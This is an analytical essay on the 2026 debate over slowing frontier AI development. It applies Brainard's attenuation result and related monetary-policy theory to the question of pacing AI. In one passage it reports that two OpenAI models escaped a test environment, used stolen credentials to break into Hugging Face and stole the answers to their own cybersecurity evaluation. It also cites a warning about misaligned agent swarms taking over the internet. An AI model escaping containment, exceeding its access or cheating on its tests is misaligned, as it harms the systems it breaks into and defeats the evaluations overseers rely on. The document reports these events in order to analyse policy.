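# Gradualism under uncertainty and the pace of AI development

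## The choice between full speed, a slower pace and a halt

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. During 2026, the companies building these models argued in public with their suppliers, their critics and several politicians over how fast that work should go. Some want full speed. Some want pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. Others want a halt, which stops that growth. A pause is a halt with an end date or a stated condition for resuming.

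Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1950s. A central bank has to set an interest rate without knowing how strongly the rate will affect prices, and it can do too little or too much. One well-known answer is to act, but by less than full knowledge would justify. That answer holds only under particular assumptions, and some kinds of uncertainty leave the best policy unchanged or call for a bolder one. It is therefore an attractive but possibly mistaken basis for arguing that AI developers should slow down without stopping because nobody knows how dangerous the next models will be or how well a slowdown would work.

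### From July to November 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They were describing recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their more capable successors. They added that each company and each country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would require.

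The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter had more than 1,200 signers a day after publication (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the total later passed 1,300. That is a small share of the workforce. An early tally counted 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind lab, or about 4 percent of the three companies' combined staff (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The share was much higher among the best-known researchers, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

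A security breach had made the subject urgent. That month OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There, Nolan reports, they stole the answers to the cybersecurity test on which OpenAI was evaluating them. In August Senator Bernie Sanders cited the breach in a letter demanding that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause at once. He quoted their companies' earlier promises to stop if safeguards fell behind.

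In mid-September, Amodei (2026) went beyond the July letter by calling for slower progress now in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were doing more of the work of building the next ones. His other reason was the Hugging Face breach. He warned that a more capable swarm of AI agents, as poorly aligned with its developers' intentions as the one in that breach, might within 6 to 12 months take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company with roughly an employee's access, a step Anthropic committed to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments to the extent that they can verify compliance. OpenAI's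 chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favorably, as did Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Altman had also just called for an agreement between the United States and China, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) calls for a US law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, sets a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and provides for pacing the frontier as a whole. Anthropic would begin on its own with a short waiting period before its new models help build their successors, and with a delay to its next large training run.

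### The positions and the reasons for them

Amodei bases his case for slowing down on what people could do with the time. He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger models. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of that study before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

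Amodei nevertheless calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can build it safely. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"*, reports that he told a conference in San Francisco that people so far get only 5 to 10 percent of AI's potential value, so there would be plenty to develop and sell at a slower pace. His position depends mostly on the belief that safety is achievable, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it.

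The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the same point. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States leads China by far less than that, so a domestic slowdown cannot provide enough time, and any adequate plan probably needs China's agreement. The group therefore favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing. The pause is thus meant to lead to a slower pace, and the group's disagreement with Amodei is largely about how long safety research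 will take.

Other advocates of stopping put more weight on the present danger. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks it irrational for anyone at a frontier company to be working on capabilities now. He argues that the situation has become dangerous enough for a company to stop alone, despite the usual objection that this hands the lead to a less careful rival. He adds that one company's stop makes it easier for the next to stop. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the race to build advanced AI, finds the July letter too soft. He argues that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 percent chance of disaster or one above 90 percent, the authorities would close it immediately.

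The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants only the option to slow AI development. Writing for it on the blog Noahpinion, Fist and Khan take the risks of automated AI research seriously but find the evidence on how much automation speeds up progress unclear. Slowing AI would be a drastic step, they write, given its potential benefits for medicine and the economy. So they recommend measures that would have few downsides if the risks turned out small: more transparency about automated research, better ways to verify what companies are doing, and groundwork for international cooperation. They also worry that without preparation, politicians under public pressure in a crisis might adopt crude measures, and they see a recent proposal to ban AI data centers as an early sign of this. Their reasoning relies on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

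Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is the most prominent opponent of any slowdown. In September he advised, "Run as fast as you can," according to a Guardian report that appears in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huang regards safety as an engineering problem that does not compete with speed. In his view, no new law is necessary because companies can test their products and hold back any they cannot show to be safe. This argument does not address the Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal testing and involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Huang has also put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero. Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026) points out that he had earlier said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control.

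Nvidia sells chips to the AI companies, so Huang has a commercial interest in their continuing to build. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he, in turn, has suggested that the alarm over AI-driven cyberattacks is also a sales pitch. The investor Michael Burry similarly charges that warnings of danger serve as hype before companies sell shares to the public. He adds that language models are not general intelligence and that there is therefore nothing meaningful to slow down. President Trump calls the fear of AI a "hoax" and says a slowdown would only benefit China. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, recalls that in 2019 Amodei was already calling GPT-2, a now primitive model, too dangerous to release.

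The suspicion about motives has some basis. When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to list its shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that a company in that position, or the industry as a whole, should police itself. The shares have since begun trading, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that they rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of the November essay, though one morning's price is weak evidence. A leader can gain from rules that preserve its lead, but it can also lose from them because it has the most to sell at the current speed. These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims about risk, but they don't show which side is right.

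People disagree about pacing partly because they have different forecasts of how fast AI would progress at full speed. Dean Ball, who works on long-range strategy at OpenAI and signed the July letter, says the slowdown he has in mind would be temporary and would leave progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Many opponents of pacing expect slower progress than that even if nobody intervenes. Mowshowitz concludes that most signers want AI to move at least as fast as their opponents want it to.

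### How an economist would pose the problem

An economist would first distinguish a policymaker's instrument from the target. The instrument is the quantity the policymaker sets directly, such as an interest rate or a cap on research compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models). The target is the outcome the policymaker wants. A loss function assigns a number to how bad each way of missing the target would be. For AI, the loss must include the harm from going too slowly as well as from going too fast. Amodei has experienced the harm of delay himself, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The best policy is the instrument setting that gives the lowest average loss, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

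The policymaker's uncertainty is like that of a guest in a rented cottage who must set an electric heater before going to bed and cannot touch it again until morning. The dial is the instrument, the target is a room at 19 degrees Celsius, and the loss is the guest's discomfort.

In the first case, the guest knows the heater well but has not seen a weather forecast. The cold of the night is an outside shock that changes the room's temperature by the same amount wherever the dial is set. In AI, a sudden advance by a foreign competitor might be such a shock.

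Now suppose that the forecast is reliable, but the guest cannot tell whether each notch on the heater's dial adds one degree or three. Economists call this parameter uncertainty, a term that covers not knowing how strongly an instrument affects the outcome and also not knowing how the outcome evolves by itself. Unlike uncertainty about the weather, uncertainty about the heater makes the temperature harder to predict with each extra notch. A government that capped research compute would be in this position if it did not know how much a given cap would slow the growth of capabilities.

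Or the guest may not know why the room is cold. If the heater is set too low, the guest should turn it up. If somebody left a window open upstairs, turning the dial will do little, and the guest should shut the window. This is model uncertainty, which means not knowing which description of the world is right, sometimes without being able to put probabilities on the candidates. In the AI debate, one description is that automated research makes progress explosive. Another, which Fist and Khan also consider possible, is that shortages of compute or diminishing returns to research hold growth to its current rate. The best policy can be quite different under each description, and carefully tuning a single policy doesn't settle which description is true.

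### When doubt changes nothing

The standard result is that uncertainty about outside shocks should not make a policymaker more cautious, although intuition suggests otherwise. Suppose the guest knows that each notch on the heater adds 2 degrees but has no weather forecast. Without heating, the room is equally likely to be at 9 or 13 degrees by morning, an average of 11. Suppose also that discomfort grows with the square of the gap between the room's temperature and the one the guest wants. A gap of 4 degrees is then four times as bad as a gap of 2, and being too hot is as bad as being too cold by the same amount.

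If the guest knew that the unheated room would be at exactly 11 degrees, the right setting would be four notches. Four is still best when the weather is unknown. It gives either 17 or 21 degrees, a miss of 2 degrees either way, so the average squared miss is 4. Three notches give 15 or 19 and five give 19 or 23, and both have an average squared miss of 8. If the unheated room could be at 5 degrees or at 17, the guest would have a worse night on average but should still choose four notches.

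Under certainty equivalence, a result that Herbert Simon and Henri Theil established in the 1950s, the best policy under uncertainty is the one that would be best if every unknown equalled its average. The result requires that the loss grow with the square of the distance between the outcome and the target, that a change in the policy instrument have a known effect proportional to its size, and that the policymaker's choice not alter the size of the unknown shocks.

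Where those assumptions hold, uncertainty alone is no argument for a middle course. Under certainty equivalence, an adviser who is sure that AI carries a moderate risk should recommend the same pace as one who thinks the risk could be negligible or enormous, provided their average estimates are the same. If those averages favor full speed or a halt, greater uncertainty is no reason to choose something in between. Much of the 2026 debate is about what to expect on average. Huang expects no catastrophe and wants full speed, while Lifland expects safety research to take many years and wants a pause. Neither argues from uncertainty, and neither would Amodei if he justified a slower pace solely by his best estimate of the danger. Fist and Khan do argue from uncertainty, but they conclude only that governments should prepare for a slowdown, not that they should begin one.

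Uncertainty by itself can favor an intermediate pace only where certainty equivalence fails, and only where it fails in the right direction. It can fail when errors in one direction are much worse than errors in the other. If a room a few degrees too cold merely annoyed the guest but one a few degrees too hot started a fire, the guest would set the dial well below four notches and might leave the heater off. Certainty equivalence can also fail when mistakes are irreversible, or when we may learn something useful before the next decision. Any of these conditions may favor a slower pace, but they may also favor a halt, or fast and drastic action of another kind.

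Economists who argue for moderation most often cite uncertainty about the strength of the policy instrument. William Brainard showed in 1967 that this uncertainty usually makes the best response smaller than it would be if the strength were known. Responding by less in total is called attenuation. It differs from gradualism, which means reaching a chosen position in several small steps instead of one large one. Suppose a hotel guest would turn an unfamiliar heater up four notches if its strength were known. A guest who settles on three notches for the night because of the uncertainty has attenuated. A guest who can get up every hour, and turns the dial one notch at a time until it reaches four, is a gradualist and still ends at the full setting.

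## Why an uncertain effect calls for a smaller response

The guest who settled on three notches had a good reason to stop short of four. Suppose the forecast is reliable and the unheated room will be at 11 degrees in the morning, 8 degrees below the target of 19. Each notch adds either one degree or three, with equal probability. A guest who relied on the average of two would choose four notches. The room would then end up at 15 degrees or 23, for an average squared miss of 16. Three notches give 14 or 20, for an average squared miss of 13. The room is now too cold on average, but its temperature varies less, and the smaller variation lowers the average squared miss by more than the lost warmth raises it. Two notches are too few, and raise the average squared miss to 20.

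In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) used a short calculation to work out how much accuracy a policymaker should give up for steadiness.

### Brainard's calculation

Let x be the setting of the instrument, y the outcome and y∗ the target. In the cottage, x is the number of notches, y is the warming by morning, and y∗ is 8 degrees. The outcome is

y = ax + u

where a is the effect of one unit of the instrument and u stands for outside shocks. The policymaker does not know a, but knows that it has an average of m and a variance of s². (The variance is the average squared distance from the average. Its square root, s, is the standard deviation, a measure of how far off the average is likely to be.) The shocks average zero, have a variance of v and are unrelated to a. The policymaker chooses x once and wants the lowest expected squared miss.

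An expected squared miss always splits into the square of the average miss and the variance of the outcome. Here the average outcome is mx. The variance is s²x² + v, because x multiplies whatever error there is in a. So

expected loss = (mx − y∗)² + s²x² + v.

As x rises from zero toward the full setting, the first term falls and the second grows. The third stays the same wherever x is, which is why uncertainty about outside shocks has no effect on the best policy. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

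2m(mx − y∗) + 2s²x = 0

and solving for x gives

x = m·y∗ / (m² + s²).

A policymaker who knew the effect would have s = 0 and would choose x = y∗/m, which we can call the full response. The best setting under uncertainty is the full response multiplied by 1/(1 + s²/m²), a fraction that depends only on how large s is compared with m. In the cottage, m is 2 and s is 1, so the fraction is 0.8 and the best setting is 3.2 notches. The nearest setting on the dial is three.

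The results below are for three levels of uncertainty, with m fixed at 1. Losses exclude the outside shocks and are percentages of the loss from leaving the instrument at zero.

| s | Best response, as a share of the full response | Loss with the best response | Loss with the full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 400% |

Ignoring moderate uncertainty increases a policymaker's loss only slightly, from 20 percent to 25. But when s equals m, the full response does no better on average than leaving the instrument alone, and when s is twice m, its average loss is four times as large.

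The best response shrinks as uncertainty grows, but it never reaches zero unless the average effect is zero. Near x = 0, a small move brings the average outcome closer to the target and adds almost no variance, because variance grows with the square of the move. The same reasoning rules out the full response. The average miss there is zero, so a slightly smaller response loses almost no accuracy but noticeably reduces the variance. Even if an instrument's effect is equally likely to be 3 or −1, and so has an even chance of making matters worse, the best response is a fifth of the full one.

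In *Policymaking under uncertainty*, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Barlevy (2009) explains that the result holds because a stronger response makes the outcome more volatile and a weaker one does not. Without this asymmetry, there would be no reason to hold back. He adds that people sometimes cite the result as a general rule for coping with uncertainty, although Brainard was careful to limit it to certain kinds of uncertainty.

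The best response under this formula does not depend on how much is at stake. If every miss did a thousand times as much harm, the loss would be a thousand times larger, but the same response would still minimize it. People who want more caution because the consequences are grave therefore need a different argument, such as that the loss rises faster in one direction than in the other.

### When the instrument's strength depends on the shocks

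So far the heater's strength has had nothing to do with the weather. Brainard also allowed for a connection between them, and it can reverse his result. Let c be the covariance of a and u, which is positive if the instrument tends to be strong when shocks push the outcome up, and negative if it tends to be strong when they push the outcome down. The variance of the outcome then gains a term, 2cx, and the best setting becomes

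x = (m·y∗ − c) / (m² + s²).

Suppose the unheated room could be at 5 degrees or at 17, again an average of 11, and each notch still adds one degree or three. If the heater's strength is unrelated to the weather, the best setting is 3.2 notches. If the heater is strong on the cold night and weak on the mild one, c is −6 and the best setting rises to 4.4 notches, because the heater adds more on the night when more heat is needed. That is higher than the guest would choose if each notch were known to add two degrees. If the heater is weak on the cold night and strong on the mild one, c is +6 and the best setting falls to 2 notches.

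The best response is larger than the full one when c is below −s²y∗/m. When c is above m·y∗, the policymaker should move the instrument in the direction opposite to the one its average effect suggests. Uncertainty is therefore guaranteed to call for a smaller response only when the instrument's strength and the outside shocks are unrelated, or nearly so. A policymaker who believes a measure will work best in the emergencies that most require it has a reason to use more of it.

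### Several uncertain instruments

A policymaker with a single target needs only one instrument if its effects are known. Brainard found that when effects are uncertain, it is generally best to use every available instrument, even for a single target, because errors in different instruments partly cancel out if they have different causes. Investors hold many different shares for the same reason.

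If the guest has a second heater that also adds one or three degrees per notch, independently of the first, the best plan is to set each to about 1.8 notches. The combined response is then 89 percent of the full response, compared with 80 percent for a single heater, and the expected squared miss falls from 12.8 to 7.1. More instruments therefore allow a stronger total response and a smaller error. If the heaters differ, the guest should use each in proportion to its average effect divided by its variance, so a weak and unreliable heater gets a low setting but not zero. The gain disappears if both heaters come from the same factory and share the same unknown defect, because they would then both be strong or both be weak.

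The calculation also extends to policymakers with more than one goal. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes a central bank that has multiple targets over several future periods and also dislikes changing its interest rate. The bank's problem has the same form as Brainard's, with matrices (tables of numbers) in place of a, x and u.

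### How central bankers came to cite Brainard

Brainard's paper is about economic policy in general. Academic studies of monetary policy long tended to assume that policymakers should act as if they were certain. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* attributed this in 1999 to the assumption that policymakers face only one form of uncertainty. Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, did most to bring Brainard's result to central bankers' attention. He called it the Brainard conservatism principle, according to *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England working paper.

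*Uncertainty, Learning, and Gradual Monetary Policy* (Sack, 1998) quotes a 1995 talk to a business forum in which Blinder defended caution. Blinder said that a central bank has to use forecasts, a theory of how money affects the economy, and numerical estimates to go with the theory, any of which may be wrong. He advised, "Don't oversteer the ship", because someone who yanks the wheel may be on the rocks a year later.

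Brainard's formula supports only part of this. Wrong numbers are a form of parameter uncertainty, for which the formula implies a smaller response. Because of certainty equivalence, an unbiased forecast that misses some outside shocks is no reason to respond less. A wrong theory may call for a different instrument. Blinder's metaphor also depends on the delay between the turn of the wheel and the ship's response, which Brainard's one-time decision leaves out.

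Later central bankers have used similar images. Jerome Powell, as chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended starting with a somewhat smaller dose of a medicine of unknown potency. Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, said that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps." *A pitfall of cautiousness*, a Banque de France blog post by Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2024), quotes both. Draghi's image is about the size of each step, so it describes gradualism and not Brainard's attenuation.

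### A smaller response and smaller steps

The literature often blurs this difference. Barlevy notes that economists commonly call Brainard's smaller response gradualism. *Monetary policy and uncertainty about the natural unemployment rate*, a Federal Reserve paper, likewise uses the word for a policy that is merely less aggressive than one that ignores parameter uncertainty. But a central bank can move slowly and still change its policy rate by a large amount. Between June 1989 and September 1992, the Federal Reserve cut its rate 24 times, mostly by a quarter of a percentage point, for a total of 6.75 points.

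Bernanke (2004) cites that episode in *Gradualism*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor. He contrasts small steps with the "cold turkey" approach, in which the central bank moves immediately to the rate it expects to end up at. He explains Brainard's result with a game of miniature golf. A player leading on the last hole has to use an unfamiliar putter and will win if they avoid a disastrous shot. They should hit the ball more softly than they would with a familiar club, accept that it may stop short, and approach the hole in a series of short putts.

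The softer first putt is attenuation, and the series of putts that eventually gets the ball into the hole is gradualism. Unlike Brainard's policymaker, the golfer can play again from wherever the ball stops, so a first putt that falls short adds only one stroke. By contrast, a guest who sets the heat too low and cannot adjust it until morning is cold all night.

Bernanke gives two more reasons for small steps that don't depend on the central bank being uncertain. The mortgage and bond rates that matter most to households and companies reflect what investors expect the central bank to do later. If it usually follows one increase with others, a small increase now has a large effect on those rates. Gradual changes may also give banks and borrowers time to adjust, although Bernanke thinks predictability matters more than small steps for the bond market. These arguments are largely about how financial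 markets anticipate a central bank, so they may not apply to other kinds of policy.

Bernanke says the player with the unfamiliar putter should instead hit harder if the hole is on a raised plateau and a ball that fails to reach the top rolls back out of bounds. He suggests that the Federal Reserve was in a similar position from 2001, when it feared that falling inflation would turn into falling prices and cut rates relatively aggressively. He concludes that uncertainty alone doesn't support a general rule, but that relatively gradual policy normally does better in studies of realistic economic models.

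### Small steps as a way of learning

Brainard's model justifies gradualism only if the policymaker learns between decisions, and Sack's paper adds that learning. Suppose the guest in the cottage has a thermometer and can adjust the dial again after an hour. Turning the dial to 3.2 notches is still the best choice for the first hour. If the room warms by 3.2 degrees, the heater must be weak, and the guest turns it up to 8 notches. If the room warms by 9.6 degrees, the heater is strong, and the guest turns it down to about 2.7. Uncertainty made the first move smaller, but in both cases the final setting is the full response to the heater's true strength.

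Learning is slower if the weather keeps changing, because the guest cannot tell how much of the warming came from the heater. Sack builds this difficulty into his model of the Federal Reserve. A higher interest rate reduces output, but the Federal Reserve does not know which of two sizes this effect has, and output also drifts for other reasons. The output observed at the last interest rate is consistent with both a strong effect and a weak one, but the further the rate moves from there, the more the output implied by the two effects differs. So the Federal Reserve moves the rate part of the way, observes what happens and moves it again.

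In the simplest version of the model, each rate change either reveals the true effect completely or reveals nothing, and the chance of revealing it is proportional to the size of the change. A very small step is safe but unlikely to reveal the effect, which could justify larger steps as deliberate experiments. *Monetary policy and uncertainty about the natural unemployment rate* weighs the value of such experiments against caution and finds that the best policy is typically still less aggressive than one that ignores the uncertainty. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* derives gradualism by extending Brainard's problem over time. In its simplest case, the best policy is the partial-adjustment rule economists already used, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each period.

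Sack also identifies a gap in Brainard's analysis. The formula moves the policymaker's choice toward x = 0, because an unknown effect multiplied by zero is zero, but it does not specify which real setting counts as zero. For a heater, it is "off". An interest rate has no equivalent setting, since a rate of zero percent can be a powerful stimulus. Sack treats the most recent rate as zero, because the central bank has just watched the economy respond to it. Caution then means staying near the rate whose effects are best understood, whether it is high or low.

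### When people expect the caution

Dupraz and colleagues raise an objection that applies even where Brainard's assumptions about the instrument hold. People may notice that the central bank habitually does too little, and act on it. Suppose a shock would push inflation 4 points above target, and the bank, uncertain about the effect of interest rates, offsets only 80 percent of any such push. If nobody anticipates this, inflation ends up 0.8 points too high on average.

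However, companies that understand the bank's habit will expect inflation to stay above the target and will raise their prices accordingly. If every extra point of expected inflation adds a point to actual inflation, the process settles when companies expect inflation to be 1 point above the target. The total push is then 5 points, of which the bank offsets 4, so inflation is 1 point too high, as the companies expected. The bank has now raised rates as much as it would have to offset the original shock completely, and inflation is still above the target.

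That is the extreme case, with a single decision and companies that anticipate it perfectly. In a version of the model where people take time to recognize the shock, Dupraz and colleagues find that the bank can be cautious at first but must eventually set the rate it would have chosen if it were not concerned about uncertainty. The objection therefore applies to a permanently smaller response, but not to starting with small steps. The model does not estimate how much harm the mistake does in practice. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, the original working paper by Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), still calls Brainard's principle wise for policymaking in general. The problem arises when the outcome depends on what people expect the policymaker to do.

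### How much of central banks' caution it explains

Central banks change interest rates slowly. In *Does the Fed Act Gradually?*, Sack (1998) found that 85.5 percent of the changes in the Federal Reserve's intended rate from 1984 to September 1997 went in the same direction as the change before. Those changes came an average of 33 days after the previous change, while reversals came an average of 103 days after. In his paper on learning, Sack estimated that after a permanent change in the rate the Federal Reserve wanted, the actual rate moved 37 percent of the way within the quarter and took five quarters to move 90 percent of the way.

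This pattern does not prove that policymakers were cautious. Glenn Rudebusch, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argued that the Federal Reserve responds fairly promptly to an economy that changes slowly, so interest rates would change slowly even if policymakers were not reluctant to move them. As evidence, he pointed out that long-term rates react less to a change in the policy rate than they would if investors expected a series of similar changes. Bernanke reports that later studies generally found that both caution and the slow pace of economic change contributed.

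To separate them, Sack fitted a statistical model to US data from October 1983 to December 1996. He calculated the interest rates that would have been best for a central bank that cared only about production growth, unemployment and inflation. When he treated the model's estimates as exact, the best policy was considerably more aggressive than the actual policy, which took about six months to catch up. When he allowed for the estimates' imprecision, the best rate was only slightly more volatile than the actual rate, and gaps between the two typically closed within three months. Parameter uncertainty thus accounted for a considerable part of the slowness.

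However, this result partly reflects the Federal Reserve's history of moving gradually. The model's estimates are most precise for the kind of policy the Federal Reserve had already followed, so uncertainty discouraged any departure from gradualism. If the Federal Reserve had a long record of bold moves, the same calculation could have favored continuing them. Sack's evidence is therefore better at explaining why a cautious institution would stay cautious than why caution was right in the first place.

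Rudebusch (2001), in *Is The Fed Too Timid?*, started from the same puzzle, that economic models often recommended much stronger responses to inflation and output than the Federal Reserve's moderate ones. He tried to close the gap by adding uncertainty and varying the model and the policymaker's preferences. According to the San Francisco Fed's (2005) summary, parameter uncertainty had essentially no effect on the best policy rule in his model and mattered less than errors in the economic data.

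Errors in data can make a policy look cautious even when it involves no attenuation in Brainard's sense. Suppose an unreliable thermometer shows that a room is 8 degrees too cold, and on average half of such a gap is measurement error. The best estimate is then that the room is 4 degrees too cold. A guest who knows the heater's strength should correct all 4 degrees, which is half of what the reading seems to require. Much apparent timidity in policy may have this cause, especially since statisticians often revise early figures for economic output.

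Brainard's formula also suggests why parameter uncertainty could matter so little for a central bank. The reduction in the response depends on the square of s/m, so it shrinks quickly as estimates improve. If s is half of m, the best response is 80 percent of the full one. If s is a fifth of m, it is 96 percent, which few observers could distinguish from the full response. Central banks can estimate m from decades of interest-rate changes, but a government trying an instrument for the first time has no such record. Rudebusch's finding is therefore weak evidence that such a government could ignore the uncertainty.

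## Applying the result to AI: what is the instrument, and what counts as doing nothing

Nobody has yet measured how well a government can set the pace of frontier AI, so Brainard's formula might seem to call for a cautious policy. No published work appears to apply the formula to AI, so the application below is an inference from his model. The nearest formal work, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), studies caps on how quickly a company may scale up a risky technology, but it does not cite Brainard and gives different reasons for caution.

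Anyone who applies the formula has to decide what the instrument is and which setting counts as zero. For AI, either decision can turn an argument for slowing down into an argument for leaving developers alone.

### Half the progress or half the restraint

Pacing has no agreed instrument. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, and distinguishes three mechanisms: speed limits on progress itself, limits on inputs such as compute, and safety gates, which are standards a developer must meet before going further. In Brainard's terms, a speed limit sets the capability gained per year. An input limit sets an amount of restraint whose effect on capability is uncertain, partly because companies can game it. A safety gate has no quantity that a government could reduce by half.

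Suppose frontier models would gain 12 units of capability over the next year if nobody restrained them. Each unit brings one unit of change to the economy and society, on average. The government aims for 8 units of change because it thinks institutions can safely absorb that much. If it knew every effect exactly, it would limit the capability gain to 8 units.

Now suppose the government does not know how much change a unit of capability brings, and that the standard deviation of this effect equals its average. The instrument is the capability gained. The full response is 8 units and the formula halves it to 4, so in this case uncertainty is a strong argument for a slower pace.

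The government might instead know what capability brings but be unsure what its own restrictions will do. If each unit of restraint removes one unit of capability on average, again with a standard deviation equal to the average, the full response is 4 units of restraint. The formula halves that to 2, which leaves an average gain of 10. The target and the degree of uncertainty are the same as before, but the government now allows more progress than it would with full knowledge.

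There are good reasons to be unsure what restraint would do. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, thinks a wiser civilization would slow AI considerably. But he also lists ways that slowing it could do harm, such as concentrating power in whoever controls AI development, giving ground to authoritarian states, or provoking a political backlash. It could also create an overhang, in which progress builds up and later reaches a society that has not adapted to it.

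The answer depends on which effect the government is unsure of, and renaming the instrument does not by itself change that effect. If the unknown is how much change capability brings, a government that thinks in terms of restraint will impose 8 units of it, which still leaves a gain of 4 units. Restraint then prevents the most change when capability would have brought the most, so it falls under Brainard's exception for an instrument that is strongest when it is most needed.

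It could easily be unsure of both. Let a be the change that each unit of capability brings and b the capability that each unit of restraint removes. Both average 1, and they are unrelated to each other. With r units of restraint, the outcome is

y = a(12 − br)

and the expected squared miss is lowest at

r = (12A − y∗) / (AB)

where y∗ is the target, A is 1 plus the variance of a, and B is 1 plus the variance of b. The table gives the average gain in capability under the best policy, when each unknown effect has a standard deviation of 1. Its columns are for governments that would choose a halt, a gain of 8 or full speed if they knew every effect.

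| What the government does not know | Would choose a halt | Would choose 8 | Would choose full speed (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What capability brings | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| What restraint achieves | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Both | 6 | 8 | 9 |

If only capability is uncertain, a government that favors full speed slows down, but one that favors a halt doesn't change its policy. The government that favors a halt eases it if only restraint is uncertain, while the one that favors full speed continues as before. All three governments choose something between the extremes only when both are uncertain, and this is the best support Brainard's model offers for a middle course.

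The figures in the halt column are the least reliable. Restraint beyond what is needed to stop progress has no further effect on capability, but the calculation counts it as an error, as though it could push capability below its present level. A government that wants a halt therefore has little reason to weaken its restrictions just because it cannot predict the effect of each one. The effect of a complete ban on frontier training may even be easier to predict than that of a partial cap. The government's reasons for holding back would have to be side effects such as those on Carlsmith's list.

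### Three candidates for zero

For AI, zero would be the setting at which the uncertain effect adds no variance. In the example, the government moves toward no further capability gain if it is unsure about the effects of capability, and toward the current rules if it is unsure about the effects of restraint. Last year's pace is another candidate for zero.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a technology starts at zero scale, where society neither gains nor loses from it. The technology is either good or bad, and society gains or loses more as a company scales it up. The company chooses the scale, which can only rise, and may know more than the regulator. But it cares too little about the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. The regulator caps the scale at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and changes the cap as new information arrives.

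Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this moving cap gives society the best worst-case result, whatever the company may learn and however strongly its interests diverge from society's in these ways. A company may stay below the cap because it has learned something discouraging. If a company that cares too little about the harm still wants to hold back, society is better off when it does. The theorem supports a speed limit as a form of regulation, but it does not imply that the limit should be below the current pace. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question open and write that the world may still be some distance from needing such a policy.

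The closest equivalent to their zero in AI is capability frozen at today's level. A freeze would remove the uncertainty about what stronger models bring, though people could still misuse existing ones. But governments can't freeze capability directly. They would have to enforce a halt on companies and other countries, and the effects of doing that are among the most uncertain in the debate. Frozen capability is therefore a plausible zero for deciding how much technology to build, but a poor one for deciding how strongly to intervene.

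A government could also follow Sack and treat the most recent setting as the zero point. Suppose models gained 6 units last year, and the government knows what another gain of 6 would bring but is unsure about the effects of any departure from it. If each government halves its departure from 6, one that would otherwise choose 8 chooses 7, one that favors a halt chooses 3, and one that favors full speed chooses 9. These gains are all moderate mainly because last year's gain was moderate.

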